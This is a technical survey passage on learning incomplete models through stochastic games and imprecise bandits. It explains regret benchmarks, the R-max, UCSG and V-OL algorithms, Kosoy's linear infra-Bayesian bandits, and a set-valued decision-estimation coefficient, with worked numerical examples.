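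A stochastic game with finitely many hidden states can't always express the assumption that the environment ignores the agent's actions. Suppose the agent sees a sequence of bits, and the designer knows only that the whole sequence was fixed in advance. Because there are infinitely many possible sequences but only finitely many states, at least two sequences that differ only after the agent's first action must start from the same state. The opponent can start there and follow one sequence if the agent's first action is a and the other if it is b. The game therefore allows environments that respond to the agent, which the designer wanted to exclude. An agent with this model might spend effort testing whether its actions can improve the bits, although the designer knows that they can't.

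Limits on long-run frequencies cause a similar problem. A game can require that a machine fails at most three times, because its state can count the failures. But it can't require that failures make up at most 1% of all steps in the long run. That constraint allows a run of failures of any length if the machine is reliable enough afterwards. A run longer than the number of states must pass through some state twice, and the opponent could repeat that loop forever, making the machine fail at every step. The designer could instead limit the probability of failure at each step to 1%, but this rules out a machine that fails in bursts.

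Other models are finite but too large to write down as tables, because a game needs at least one state for each situation it distinguishes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests describing them more compactly in *infra-Bayesian logic*, a form of higher-order logic in which a predicate describes a set of probability distributions instead of a set of objects. Kosoy considers this logic a natural way to describe infra-MDPs and infra-POMDPs, because the main part of such a model is the rule that assigns a credal set to each state and action. Technical difficulties have so far prevented a complete definition of what the logic's formulas mean.

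Environments that clone the agent are further from the finite case. Kosoy considers a population of robots that the environment can copy, and asks what a randomly chosen robot would remember. Each robot is in state 0 or state 1. Action c puts each robot in either state with equal probability. Action a duplicates each robot in state 0 and leaves those in state 1 alone, while action b duplicates each robot in state 1 and leaves those in state 0 alone.

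If all the robots take action c and then a, two thirds of the resulting population will remember that c led to state 0, but only one third will if they take c and then b. The apparent effect of c therefore depends on what the robots do afterwards. No single environment can reproduce this, because an environment determines the probability of each observation from the past alone.

A game could allow any probability between one third and two thirds, but it would lose the connection with the next action. The range would also have to widen with further copying. If the robots take c once and then a ten times, 1,024 of every 1,025 remember that c led to state 0.

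Kosoy keeps the connection by using the same device infra-Bayesianism uses for predictors. The opponent picks a time and guesses the robots' policy up to then. It simulates the population, draws one robot at random and lets the agent experience that robot's history step by step. The agent receives the maximum reward if it departs from the guessed policy, and also at every step after the chosen time, so the opponent has a reason to choose a late time. The guess can therefore cover any number of future actions, and no finite set of states can record every possible guess.

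## Learning an unknown stochastic game from play

A planner that knows the rules of a stochastic game can compute the policy with the highest guaranteed value. A learner has to discover the rules by playing, while its opponent influences which parts of the game it sees. Some algorithms still achieve nearly the highest guaranteed value, even without seeing the opponent's moves. But doing as well as the best response to the opponent's actual play can take exponentially many episodes.

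### Two benchmarks for regret

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the learner gets a reward of 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. The value of this game is 0.5, which the learner can guarantee on average by tossing a coin. If the opponent plays heads 70% of the time, the best response is to always play heads, which earns 0.7 per round on average. A learner that tosses a coin for 1,000 rounds has no regret against the value, but on average it earns 200 points less than the best response.

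Let V* be the value of the game, Vₖ the learner's expected reward in episode k, and Vₖ(π) the reward that a policy π would have earned against the opponent's policy in that episode. The two kinds of regret over K episodes are

regret against the value = Σₖ (V* − Vₖ)

regret against the best response = max over π of Σₖ (Vₖ(π) − Vₖ)

The second regret is at least as large as the first, because one of the policies π guarantees at least V* against any opponent. The first can be negative if the opponent plays badly. As *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* (2023) notes, low regret against the value requires a good defence but doesn't require exploiting the opponent's weaknesses.

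In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays rock for the first half of the rounds and paper for the second. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value of the game is 0, but a learner that always played paper would earn 500 points in 1,000 rounds.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark between these two, the *empirical Nash value*, which is the value of the game if the opponent can use only the policies it actually used in each state. An opponent that can play only rock or paper can limit the learner to 1/3 of a point per round, so the benchmark in this example is 333 points. If the opponent never changes its policy, the empirical Nash value equals the reward of the best response.

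For an incomplete model, the value of the game is what the model guarantees the learner, so it is natural to measure regret against that value. The learner can still exploit a predictable opponent if the hypothesis class contains a narrower model that is also true. For example, a model in which the opponent plays heads at least 65% of the time guarantees 0.65 per round.

### Optimism about the rules, pessimism about the opponent

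An agent in an MDP can alternate between exploring and using what it knows. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) argued in *R-max* that this doesn't carry over to games, because the opponent may be able to keep the learner from exploring what it wants to. Their algorithm always follows the policy with the best guarantee in a model that assigns the maximum reward to every combination of moves that has rarely occurred. If the opponent's play leads to such a combination, the learner collects data about it. Otherwise, the learner earns nearly the guaranteed value or more, because the model overestimates rewards only for combinations that don't occur.

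R-max doesn't need resets, but it must observe the opponent's moves and know the maximum reward. Its benchmark is the best average reward that a policy can guarantee to approach within T steps from any state. With high probability, its average reward comes within 2ε of this benchmark after a number of steps polynomial in T, 1/ε and the size of the game. The polynomial is so large that with 20 states, 5 moves per player, T = 100 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ trials of each combination of state and moves before treating it as known.

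Brafman and Tennenholtz also suggested using stochastic games when a designer doesn't want to describe some aspect of the environment with probabilities. Kosoy later proposed the same use for finite games.

*Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) extends UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm for finite MDPs, to games without resets. The extended algorithm, UCSG, observes the opponent's moves and counts how often each combination of state, action and opponent's move has occurred. Like UCRL2, it estimates the transition probabilities with error margins of roughly 1/√count, and starts a new phase with a new policy whenever a count has doubled. At the start of each phase, it picks a game with the highest or very nearly the highest value among all those within the margins. It then computes a policy that guarantees this value in that game against the worst opponent.

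Suppose that each round ends in success or failure, and that the learner has the following record:

| | Opponent plays x | Opponent plays y |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays a | 60% success in 400 trials | 60% success in 400 trials |
| Learner plays b | 90% success in 400 trials | 25% success in 4 trials |

With a margin of 1/√count, the estimates from 400 trials could be 5 percentage points too low, and the estimate from 4 trials could be 50 points too low. In the most optimistic game, action a succeeds 65% of the time, while action b succeeds 95% of the time against x and 75% against y. The worst case for b is 75%, which is higher than 65% for a, so the learner plays b.

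If the opponent plays x, the learner succeeds about 90% of the time, more than the 75% it counted on. If the opponent plays y, the learner may do badly, but after four more rounds the count has doubled and the phase ends. If b has then succeeded in 2 of 8 trials against y, its optimistic success rate has fallen to about 60%, and the learner switches to a.

A learner that was pessimistic about both the rules and the opponent would assume that b never succeeds against y, so it would never play b, even if the true success rate was 75%. A learner that was optimistic about both would expect b to succeed 95% of the time, and an opponent that always played y could limit its success rate to 25% forever.

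The proof splits the regret in each phase into four parts. The first is how much the true value exceeds the guarantee in the optimistic game, which is at most a small planning error. The second is that guarantee minus what the policy would earn in the optimistic game against the actual opponent, which is never positive because the guarantee already assumes the worst opponent. The third comes from the difference between the optimistic game and the true one, and the fourth from chance. The third part depends on how much reward the learner can lose by ending up in the wrong state. In an MDP, the diameter limits this loss.

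### When the opponent can block the way

In a game, the time it takes to reach a state depends on both players. Suppose the opponent can lock the learner in a room with no rewards. An agent that knew the game would stay out, but a learner may go in while exploring. It then loses reward at every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Wei and colleagues consider three conditions:

| The learner reaches every state within D steps on average | Regret after T steps |
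|---|---|
| whatever both players do | D³S⁵A + DS√(AT) |
| whatever the opponent does, if the learner heads there | (DS²AT²)^(1/3) |
| only if the players cooperate | can grow in proportion to T |

The table gives regret relative to the value, leaving out constants and logarithms. A is the number of pairs of moves. The second condition is the closest counterpart of a finite diameter. With D = 10, S = 20 and 5 moves per player, the regret under this condition is at most about 464,000 after a million steps, or 0.46 per step. The first condition gives a better rate, but its fixed term is 80 billion in this example, so its bound becomes the smaller one only after about 85 trillion steps.

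The rate is slower under the second condition because part of the UCRL2 proof no longer works. In a game, the diameter limits the difference in value between states only if the opponent plays its best reply to the learner's policy, which the real opponent may not do.

Wei and colleagues therefore analyse the game in stretches of H steps. Treating each stretch separately adds about TD/H to the total regret, and errors in the estimated probabilities add about S√(HAT). Longer stretches reduce the first term and increase the second, and the best choice of H gives regret of order T^(2/3). *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) calls this rate suboptimal and attributes it to the approximation by stretches.

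The second condition is demanding for an incomplete model because the opponent can do anything the designer hasn't ruled out. Suppose a designer doesn't know how often a door will be unlocked. If the model allows any probability, the opponent can keep the door locked forever and D is infinite, even if the real door is always unlocked. If the designer knows that each attempt succeeds with probability at least 5%, the robot needs at most 20 attempts on average. The designer therefore has to know a positive minimum probability for every transition the learner may need to recover from a mistake. The tiger model from the previous section fails the condition however much the designer knows, because extinction is permanent.

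### Learning without seeing the opponent's moves

R-max and UCSG both count the opponent's moves, but in an incomplete model the learner often can't see them. The conservation group sees whether the tigers survived the year, but not which risk between 8% and 20% the opponent chose. Appel and Kosoy therefore consider it unnatural to assume visible moves in such models. When the moves are hidden, the learner can't determine the transition probabilities even from unlimited data, because an action's effects can depend on the hidden move.

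In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed that a learner can have low regret against the game's value, at least in episodic games. Their algorithm, V-OL, learns without estimating the transition probabilities. For each state and step, it keeps one value estimate and runs a separate bandit algorithm to choose the action. The bandit algorithm allows for an adversary who can change the actions' payoffs. An action's payoff is its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. V-OL keeps its value estimates optimistic by adding a bonus that shrinks with each visit to the state at that step.

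With H steps per episode, at most S states at each step and A actions, the regret after K episodes is of order

H² · (SA)^(1/3) · K^(2/3)

for K of at least H³SA, apart from a term that doesn't grow with K.

This bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has. Ten other players with five actions each have nearly ten million joint moves, so a bound that grew with this number would be useless. The opponent in an incomplete model can also have many moves. If it responds to the agent's action, each of its moves has to specify a response to every action the agent could take. With 4 possible responses to each of the agent's 5 actions, the opponent has 4⁵ = 1,024 moves in every state.

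The exponent 2/3 comes from the difficulty of tracking a changing opponent. Suppose a state at the second step gives a reward of 1 in the first 990,000 episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. A learner that averages all its data still values the state at 0.99 at the end. Over the last 10,000 episodes, it overestimates the state's reward by at least 9,900 in total, and it uses these estimates to choose its actions at the first step.

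V-OL reduces the problem by giving more weight to recent data, but a learner that effectively uses only the last W episodes has less data to average out noise. Over K episodes, slow adaptation adds roughly W to the regret, and relearning adds roughly K/√W. The two terms are equal when W is K^(2/3), which is 10,000 when K is one million.

Liu and colleagues developed an algorithm of the same family that adapts to how much the opponent's policy changes. Ignoring other factors, its regret against the empirical Nash value is of order √K if the opponent's policy is fixed, at most √(LK) if the opponent switches policies L times, and still K^(2/3) in the worst case.

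The same group then reached √K against every opponent. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, prove regret of order

H^(3/2) · S · √(AK)

where S now counts the states of all steps together. Their algorithm keeps a long list of possible value tables and checks whether each is consistent with what the learner observes. If a table predicts a better future than the next reward and its own prediction for the next state justify, it loses weight. The learner then mixes the policies that go with the tables, with different proportions in different states, so that its estimates stay close to what the mixture earns over the whole episode. They report that GPT-6 materially influenced both the algorithm and the proofs.

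The result settles what is possible, but the algorithm needs too much computation to run on a game of moderate size. With 10 steps, 20 states per step, 5 actions and a million episodes, the list contains more than 10^1,000 tables. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is also lower than V-OL's only after about 800 million episodes. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √K is still open.

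These theorems suit incomplete models better than the earlier theorems do, but they still require resets. They also assume that the opponent commits to a policy before each episode and that this policy depends only on the current state. Incomplete models usually allow behavior that violates these assumptions, such as a person reacting to something the robot did a few minutes earlier in the same episode.

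### Why the best response is out of reach

Tian and colleagues also proved that a learner that doesn't see the opponent's moves can't compete with the best response. For any algorithm there is a game on which the regret is at least of order

min(√(2ᴴ · K), K)

The game is a variant of the combination lock. Each step has two states, labelled 0 and 1, and the opponent tosses a coin before each episode to decide which one is on the path to a final reward. The right action depends on the label and on a secret digit that never changes, so a fixed policy that uses the secret digits gets the reward every time. The learner sees random labels whether or not it has already made a mistake, so, as with the original lock, it learns nothing unless it guesses every digit correctly in the same episode.

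A learner that sees the opponent's moves can still face this difficulty. Liu, Wang and Jin showed that an opponent with a memory can imitate any POMDP. After each of the learner's actions, the opponent picks the next observation with the probability the POMDP would give it. The game's state only has to record the latest observation and action. A combination-lock POMDP then becomes a game with a small constant number of states, and the regret against the best response is at least of order min(K, 2ᴴ), even though the opponent isn't hostile and never changes its policy.

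The problem remains exponentially hard if the opponent has no memory but picks one of H policies at random before each episode. The number of episodes needed becomes feasible if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. In that case, Liu, Wang and Jin obtain regret of order √(H⁴S²AK) against the best policy that depends only on the current state, where A again counts pairs of moves. This assumption might suit a program with published code, but not the weather or a person. With revealed policies, driving average regret to zero is still computationally hard, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent picks from a small, known set of policies.

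Appel and Kosoy cite the result of Tian and colleagues as their reason for measuring regret against the value.

### Two learners in the same game

Suppose Alice and Bob are both learners whose average regret against the value vanishes. Neither has to simulate the other. Alice's hypothesis class only has to contain the game they are playing, with Bob's moves left open, and Bob's only has to contain the same game from his side.

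In a zero-sum game where both players have these guarantees, their average rewards converge to those of an equilibrium as their average regrets go to zero. Suppose Alice and Bob play 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, and the winner of each round gets one point. If each has a regret of at most 30, each earns at least 470 points, so neither can earn more than 530. Without resets, convergence also requires that neither player can lock the other into a bad state.

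The argument relies on the two guaranteed values adding up to the total reward. They do if both players can randomize and neither sees the other's current choice. If each player's model instead lets the other player respond to their choice, as Appel and Kosoy's models do, both guaranteed values in matching pennies are 0, and any division of the points is consistent with the guarantees. Liu and colleagues therefore note that a bound against the value of such a model doesn't imply a bound for games with simultaneous moves.

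Even when the rewards converge, the strategies may not converge to an equilibrium. In a game where Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, Alice earns 1 if the choices match and Bob earns 1 if they differ. If Alice always plays heads and Bob alternates between heads and tails, each earns an average of 0.5 per round, which is the value of the game, so neither has regret against the value. But they are not in equilibrium, because Bob could win every round by always playing tails.

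A designer who controls both players can find equilibrium strategies more directly. In a training version of UCSG, the second player always looks for the best reply to the first player's current policy. If each player can reach every state against the other, the algorithm finds a policy that guarantees the first player a payoff within ε of the game's value after about DS²A/ε³ steps. For the earlier example with ε = 0.1, that is 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

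The guarantees are much weaker in games that are not zero-sum. Tian and colleagues treat all the other players as a single opponent that tries to minimize the learner's reward. The learner is guaranteed only what it could secure against this opponent, which is never more than its reward in a Nash equilibrium and may be much less.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob each choose between two cafés every day and get a reward of 1 if they meet. The most Alice can guarantee is an expected reward of 0.5, by tossing a coin. If both toss coins forever, they meet half the time, and neither has any regret against the value or against the best response, because both cafés are equally good against a coin toss. But they could meet every day by always going to the same café.

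*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks for guarantees that cover several agents at once. These could show that play converges to some kind of equilibrium or set a lower limit on each agent's reward. A bound on regret against the value gives such a limit, but it is low when the agents would gain from cooperating.

A cooperative partner may also retaliate. If Bob stops cooperating for good the first time Alice fails to cooperate, she can lose his cooperation by exploring once. Regret against the best response doesn't include this loss, because it compares Alice's reward with what other policies would have earned against the policies Bob actually used.

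*Policy regret* does count it, because it accounts for how Bob would have responded to a different policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that low policy regret is hard to achieve in general, and gives algorithms with policy regret of order √T for opponents that have limited memory and respond consistently to the learner's policies. These algorithms don't cover Bob, because he never forgets even a single betrayal.

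## Learning set-valued models: bandits and tabular reinforcement learning

The algorithms for stochastic games learn one kind of incomplete model, a game with finitely many visible states. Kosoy and Appel have since developed a regret theory for incomplete models in general. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to every action, and the learner must learn from experience which hypotheses hold. The theory is most developed for bandits, whose options are called *arms*. It also covers games with states if the games restart after each episode.

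### Why hiding the worst case doesn't pay

Suppose each of two arms gives a reward of 0 or 1. In every round, the opponent can set the probability of a reward of 1 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 for arm 1, and anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6 for arm 2. Arm 2 guarantees the higher expected reward, so the benchmark is 0.5 per round.

The learner doesn't know these ranges. It has two hypotheses, which differ only about arm 1. The true one puts arm 1's minimum at 0.4, and the false one puts it at 0.7. An optimistic learner starts with the false hypothesis, because it implies a higher guaranteed payoff, and plays arm 1 until the average payoff contradicts that hypothesis.

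The opponent could hide arm 1's worst case by setting its chance to 0.9. The learner would then keep its false hypothesis but earn 0.4 more per round than the benchmark. If the opponent drops the chance to 0.4 after 1,000 rounds, the average takes another 667 rounds to fall to 0.7. By then the learner has earned about 1,167 units, compared with a benchmark of 833. When the average falls clearly below 0.7, the learner discards the false hypothesis and switches to arm 2.

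The opponent does better by showing the worst case immediately. An arm with a chance of at least 0.7 has less than a 1% probability of averaging 0.4 or less over 26 rounds, so the learner can reject the false hypothesis after about that many rounds. By then it has lost 0.1 per round, or about 2.6 units in total.

The learner therefore only needs to notice when an arm gives less reward than the learner's current hypothesis guarantees, which doesn't require finding the true credal sets. With two arms, an ordinary algorithm for adversarial bandits would also work, but its regret grows with the number of arms. With infinitely many arms, the learner needs some structure that connects them.

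### Linear constraints

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average numbers of leisure trips and of trips on the cross road are constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema trips depends on the weather, the films and the lights, and the model lets the opponent choose it.

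Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 300 trips on the cross road, and each light has a one-minute cycle. If the city gives each direction green half the time, drivers wait 150 minutes in total, whichever way the residents go. No other setting guarantees a lower total. A city that knew everyone was going to the beach could reduce the total to about 100 minutes, but the benchmark doesn't require the city to predict this.

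The usual bandit theories don't fit this problem. Stochastic bandit theory assumes that each arm has a fixed distribution of outcomes. Adversarial bandit theory allows the outcomes to change, but with infinitely many arms it requires the reward to depend on the arm in some regular way. Here a small change to one light could send all the residents to the other road. Kosoy requires only the constraints on the opponent to be regular.

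In the linear setting, each hypothesis z permits the outcome distributions μ that satisfy a system of equations for the chosen arm a:

F(a, z, μ) = 0

F is linear in z and linear in μ, but can depend on the arm in any continuous way. The equations restrict only the average outcome. In the traffic example, one equation fixes the average number of leisure trips and another fixes the average on the cross road.

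Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a *confidence set* of hypotheses that are still plausible. It picks the hypothesis in this set with the highest guaranteed value and plays the arm that is best under that hypothesis. It repeats this arm until the average outcome is further from what the hypothesis permits than chance can explain. It then discards every hypothesis that this average contradicts and picks a new one.

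Suppose the city's current hypothesis is 400 leisure trips, but the daily count averages 600. The city can discard 400 and every other number far from 600, such as 900, without knowing how the opponent chose to split the trips.

If a hypothesis has not been contradicted after n rounds with the same arm, the average outcome is within about 1/√n of the outcomes that the hypothesis permits. Kosoy assumes that the reward is a convex function of the outcome, so the average reward is at least the reward of the average outcome. The average reward is therefore at most about 1/√n below the value the hypothesis guarantees, and the loss over the n rounds is at most about √n. If the algorithm goes through J hypotheses in T rounds, these losses add up to a regret of at most about √(JT). J stays small because each contradiction removes a large part of the confidence set.

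According to Appel and Kosoy, the full bound is of order

Z² · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(WT)

apart from logarithms. Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of equations. The sine and R describe the geometry of the constraints. The number of arms doesn't appear.

The growth with T is the best possible. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that ordinary stochastic linear bandits are a special case, and every algorithm for those has regret of order at least √T on some problem. They add that the learner can't discover freedom that the opponent never uses, but loses nothing by not knowing about it.

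### Why equations work better than inequalities

The two-arm example doesn't fit the linear setting because its constraints are inequalities. If the learner observes only the reward, an equation either fixes the average reward or leaves it unconstrained. Kosoy notes that simple classes of inequalities on the average reward often have poor regret bounds.

A calculation shows how poor they can be. Let each arm be a direction x in a space of 100 dimensions, and let the hypothesis be an unknown direction θ. In an ordinary linear bandit, the average reward is θ · x, the cosine of the angle between them. If there were no noise, trying one arm along each axis would be enough to find θ.

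Now suppose the model specifies only that the average reward is *at least* θ · x. The arm that points along θ still has the best guarantee, which is 1. But the opponent can give a reward of exactly 1/2 for every arm more than 60 degrees from θ. The learner then gets no hint of where θ is until it tries an arm within 60 degrees, and in 100 dimensions only about one direction in 20 million is that close. The search takes about 10 million rounds on average, and in each round the learner receives half a unit less than the best guarantee.

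An equation can describe the same guarantee if the learner observes something besides the reward. Suppose there is a warning light, and the model says that

chance of the light = σ · (average reward − θ · x)

for a known constant σ. A chance can't be negative, so the average reward is again at least θ · x. But an opponent that pays more than the minimum now has to turn on the light sometimes, and the light gives the learner information about θ.

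If σ is 0.001, the light comes on in at most 0.15% of rounds when the opponent gives a reward of 1/2. The learner waits at least 667 rounds on average before first seeing it, and loses about 333 units of reward. With σ = 0.0001, it loses ten times as much. No algorithm can avoid this loss, because the learner has almost no information before the light comes on.

The sine in Kosoy's bound measures this difficulty. The angle is the one at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. In this example, the boundary is the line where the light never comes on, and the sine is almost exactly σ. When the angle is small, an outcome can nearly satisfy the equations and still be far from every outcome the model permits. For instance, if θ · x is 1, an average reward of 1/2 with the light always off violates the equation by only 0.0005.

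R is a generalized condition number that measures how unevenly the equations respond to changes in the outcome. If one hypothesis multiplies an outcome by 1 and another multiplies it by 0.01, the same violation means an error a hundred times larger under the second. The warning light example shows that some dependence on the sine is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that dependence on R is. Kosoy's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), also proves lower bounds for special cases.

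Neither parameter appears in the classical theory of linear bandits, so a designer has to check a model's geometry as well as its number of unknowns. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy reports that constraints on conditional probabilities are favorable by both measures. For example, a doctor might know how one symptom depends on two others but be unable to predict one of those two.

By adding measurements to the outcome, the designer can also use an equation to limit the average reward to an interval. If the reward r lies between −1 and 1, the designer can treat the pair (r, r²) as the outcome. The equation "r² averages 0.25" then limits the average reward to between −0.5 and 0.5, although the learner still observes only the reward.

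### The decision-estimation coefficient

Linear structure is one way to make a class learnable. Appel and Kosoy looked for a quantity that measures how hard any class is to learn. They started from the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary models, where each action has a single distribution of outcomes.

The coefficient uses the squared *Hellinger distance* between two distributions:

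D²(μ, ν) = ½ · Σₒ (√μ(o) − √ν(o))²

Telling the two apart takes roughly 1/D² observations. For coins that land heads 50% and 60% of the time, D² is about 0.005, so it takes around 200 tosses.

Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate of the environment, v_M(a) the expected reward of action a under model M, and V_M the expected reward of the best action. The agent picks a probability distribution p over actions. In the version that Foster, Golowich and Han published in 2023, the coefficient is

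dec_ε(M̄) = min over p of max over M of [ V_M − E v_M(a) ]

where a is drawn from p and the maximum covers only the models with E D²(M̄(a), M(a)) ≤ ε². These are the models that the agent's actions would barely distinguish from its estimate. The coefficient is small if the agent can always find actions that either earn nearly the best reward or reveal that the estimate is wrong. In an analysis of T rounds, ε² is roughly 1/T.

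Suppose the agent estimates that each of two arms pays half the time. The estimate is right for arm 2, but arm 1 pays either 60% or 40% of the time. With ε² = 0.01, which corresponds to about 100 rounds, no choice of actions reliably distinguishes either of these two models from the estimate. The agent can do no better than play each arm half the time, which loses 0.05 per round under either model, so the coefficient is 0.05. With ε² = 0.001, playing arm 1 slightly more than 20% of the time distinguishes both models from the estimate, so the coefficient no longer includes them.

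### Changes for set-valued models

With credal sets, an observation can be consistent with a model even if the model permits very different outcomes. Appel and Kosoy therefore use an asymmetric distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν)

The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero when Φ contains Ψ. If arm 1 has paid 90% of the time, the distance from this estimate to the model "between 0.4 and 0.9" is zero, because the data are no evidence against the model. The squared distance from the model to the estimate is about 0.16.

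They also change how the coefficient measures loss. It compares V_M, now the best guaranteed value under M, with the agent's estimate of its expected reward. If arm 1 is yielding 0.9 and the best guarantee is 0.5, playing arm 1 counts as a gain of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, even though arm 1 itself guarantees only 0.4. As in the two-arm example, an arm's worst case does no harm as long as it doesn't show up in the rewards.

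The third change replaces the sharp limit on distance with a gradual one. Appel and Kosoy could not extend the classical algorithm directly, because it gave no guarantee for models just outside the limit. In their *fuzzy* coefficient, an adversary spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the models:

dec_ε(M̄) = min over p of max over weights w of Σ over M of w(M) · [ V_M − E v_M̄(a) ]

subject to Σ over M of w(M) · E D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) ≤ ε². A model at twice the permitted squared distance can receive a weight of 1/2, so half of its loss counts.

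The coefficient of a class is the largest value over all possible estimates. Appel and Kosoy proved that this maximum doesn't increase when the estimates can be credal sets. The agent can therefore use an ordinary probability distribution as its estimate, even though its hypotheses are sets.

### From estimates to decisions

Their algorithm extends Estimations to Decisions (E2D), by Foster and colleagues. In each round, an estimator supplies a distribution of outcomes for every action. E2D finds the distribution over actions that achieves the minimum in the coefficient, draws an action from it and observes the outcome. It then drops any hypothesis whose total distance from the past estimates has become too large.

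The regret after T rounds is at most

2T · dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

where β limits the total squared distance from the estimates to a true model, α limits how much the estimates overstate the reward in total, and δ is the probability that either limit fails.

A small β ensures a small α for ordinary models, but not for credal sets. Suppose an arm's reward is at least 0.7 under a true model, the actual reward is 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is compatible with the model, so it adds nothing to β, but it overstates the reward by 0.1 every round.

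Appel and Kosoy therefore built an estimator that controls both. Like Kosoy's earlier forecaster, it works as a betting market in which the estimates are the prices and each hypothesis has a bettor. To limit α, they added a pessimistic bettor that makes money when the prices overstate the reward.

For a finite class of N hypotheses and finitely many outcomes, this gives

β ≤ ln(2N/δ)

α ≤ √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

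With 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is 14.5 and α is about 5,400. If the coefficient equals ε, the regret is at most about 15,000, or 0.015 per round. With a million hypotheses, this bound would rise only to about 16,600. The regret due to estimation therefore grows slowly with the size of the class, and when a class is hard to learn, the reason is usually a large coefficient.

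For infinite classes, the estimator uses finitely many models and enlarges each credal set slightly, so that at least one enlarged model is true. An ordinary model can't be enlarged to cover nearby models, so the classical proof works differently. If the class has finite Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, β grows only in proportion to that dimension times log T.

In the linear setting, the coefficient is at most of order (1/sine + 1) · R · √(WZ) · ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Together with the estimator, this reduces the factor Z² in Kosoy's bound to Z, the same dependence on dimension as in ordinary linear bandits. With Z = 10, W = 4, a sine of 0.5 and R = 2, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the old bound after a million rounds is 1.2 million and the new one is 120,000. If the reward is at most 1 per round, only the new bound is informative, because the old one exceeds the number of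 rounds.

### Power-law learnability

A class is *power-law learnable* if some algorithm has regret of order at most Tᑫ on every model in the class, for some q below 1. This is stricter than requiring the average regret to vanish. For example, regret of T/ln T vanishes on average, but so slowly that it is still 0.036 per round after a trillion rounds.

Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds depend on how fast the coefficient shrinks with ε. Leaving out logarithms and the cost of estimation, they compare as follows:

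| The coefficient shrinks like | Regret is at most of order | Regret is at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | no bound |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The gaps are wide. After a million rounds, the two expressions in the second row are about 31,600 and 1,000. For ordinary models, Foster and colleagues have a much tighter lower bound.

The bounds are still enough to determine whether a power law is possible for most classes of interest. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and some estimator has α and β that both grow more slowly than T^c for some c < 1, the class is power-law learnable. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, the class is not power-law learnable. Such an estimator exists for every class with finitely many outcomes and finite Minkowski–Bouligand dimension. For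 other classes, a small coefficient alone doesn't prove the class is learnable.

The classification also doesn't show how large the constants are. A class with a million arms, only one of which ever gives a reward, is power-law learnable because the number of arms is finite. But if the agent estimates that no arm gives a reward, it can't check them all in much less than a million rounds, and the coefficient stays close to 1 until ε² is about one millionth.

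### Tabular robust reinforcement learning

Appel and Kosoy also applied their theory to robust MDPs with finitely many visible states. In their version, the credal sets cover the reward as well as the next state. Most earlier work on learning robust MDPs assumes that the agent trains in a simulator and that the real world differs from it by at most a known distance. Appel and Kosoy's agent has no simulator and must learn the credal sets while the opponent chooses from them.

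To fit this problem into the theory of one-step decisions, they treat an entire episode as one round. The agent's action is its policy for the episode, and the outcome is everything that happens in it. The opponent can base its choices on earlier episodes and on everything that has happened in the current one, whereas V-OL's guarantee only covers opponents that cannot react to earlier events in the same episode.

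The class of all such models has infinitely many dimensions, because a credal set can have any convex shape. But the agent doesn't need to learn the shape. In each state and at each step, it is enough to know one good action and one inequality:

expected [reward + f(next state)] ≥ c

where f gives the guaranteed future reward from each state, and c is the guaranteed reward from the present state onwards.

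In the tiger example, a year with living tigers is worth 1, or 0.8 if the conservation group pays for protection. With two years left, not protecting the tigers guarantees 1.8. With three years left, protecting them guarantees 2.49 (0.8 + 0.94 × 1.8), while leaving them unprotected guarantees only 2.44 (1 + 0.8 × 1.8). The group needs to know only that in a year with protection, the reward plus 1.8 times the chance of survival is at least 2.49, so it can ignore the range of risks without protection.

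Every robust MDP implies a simpler model made of such inequalities, with the same guaranteed value. An agent with low regret on the simpler models therefore has low regret on all of them. For each state and step, the agent has to learn about S numbers for f, one for c and the good action. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, β is of order HS² and the coefficient is of order √(HSA) · ε. Substituting ε = √(β/T) gives regret of order

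H · √(S³AT)

after T episodes, apart from logarithms. This bound assumes that the opponent has at least one way of playing under which the agent never expects more than 1 unit of further reward in an episode.

With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, the bound becomes informative after about 4 million episodes. On the same reward scale, V-OL's bound becomes informative after about 100,000 episodes, and Appel and Kosoy's bound falls below V-OL's only after S⁷A episodes, or 6.4 billion. In practice, the advantage of Appel and Kosoy's algorithm would be that it allows a more flexible opponent rather than that it has a better rate, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

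### Learning the sets themselves

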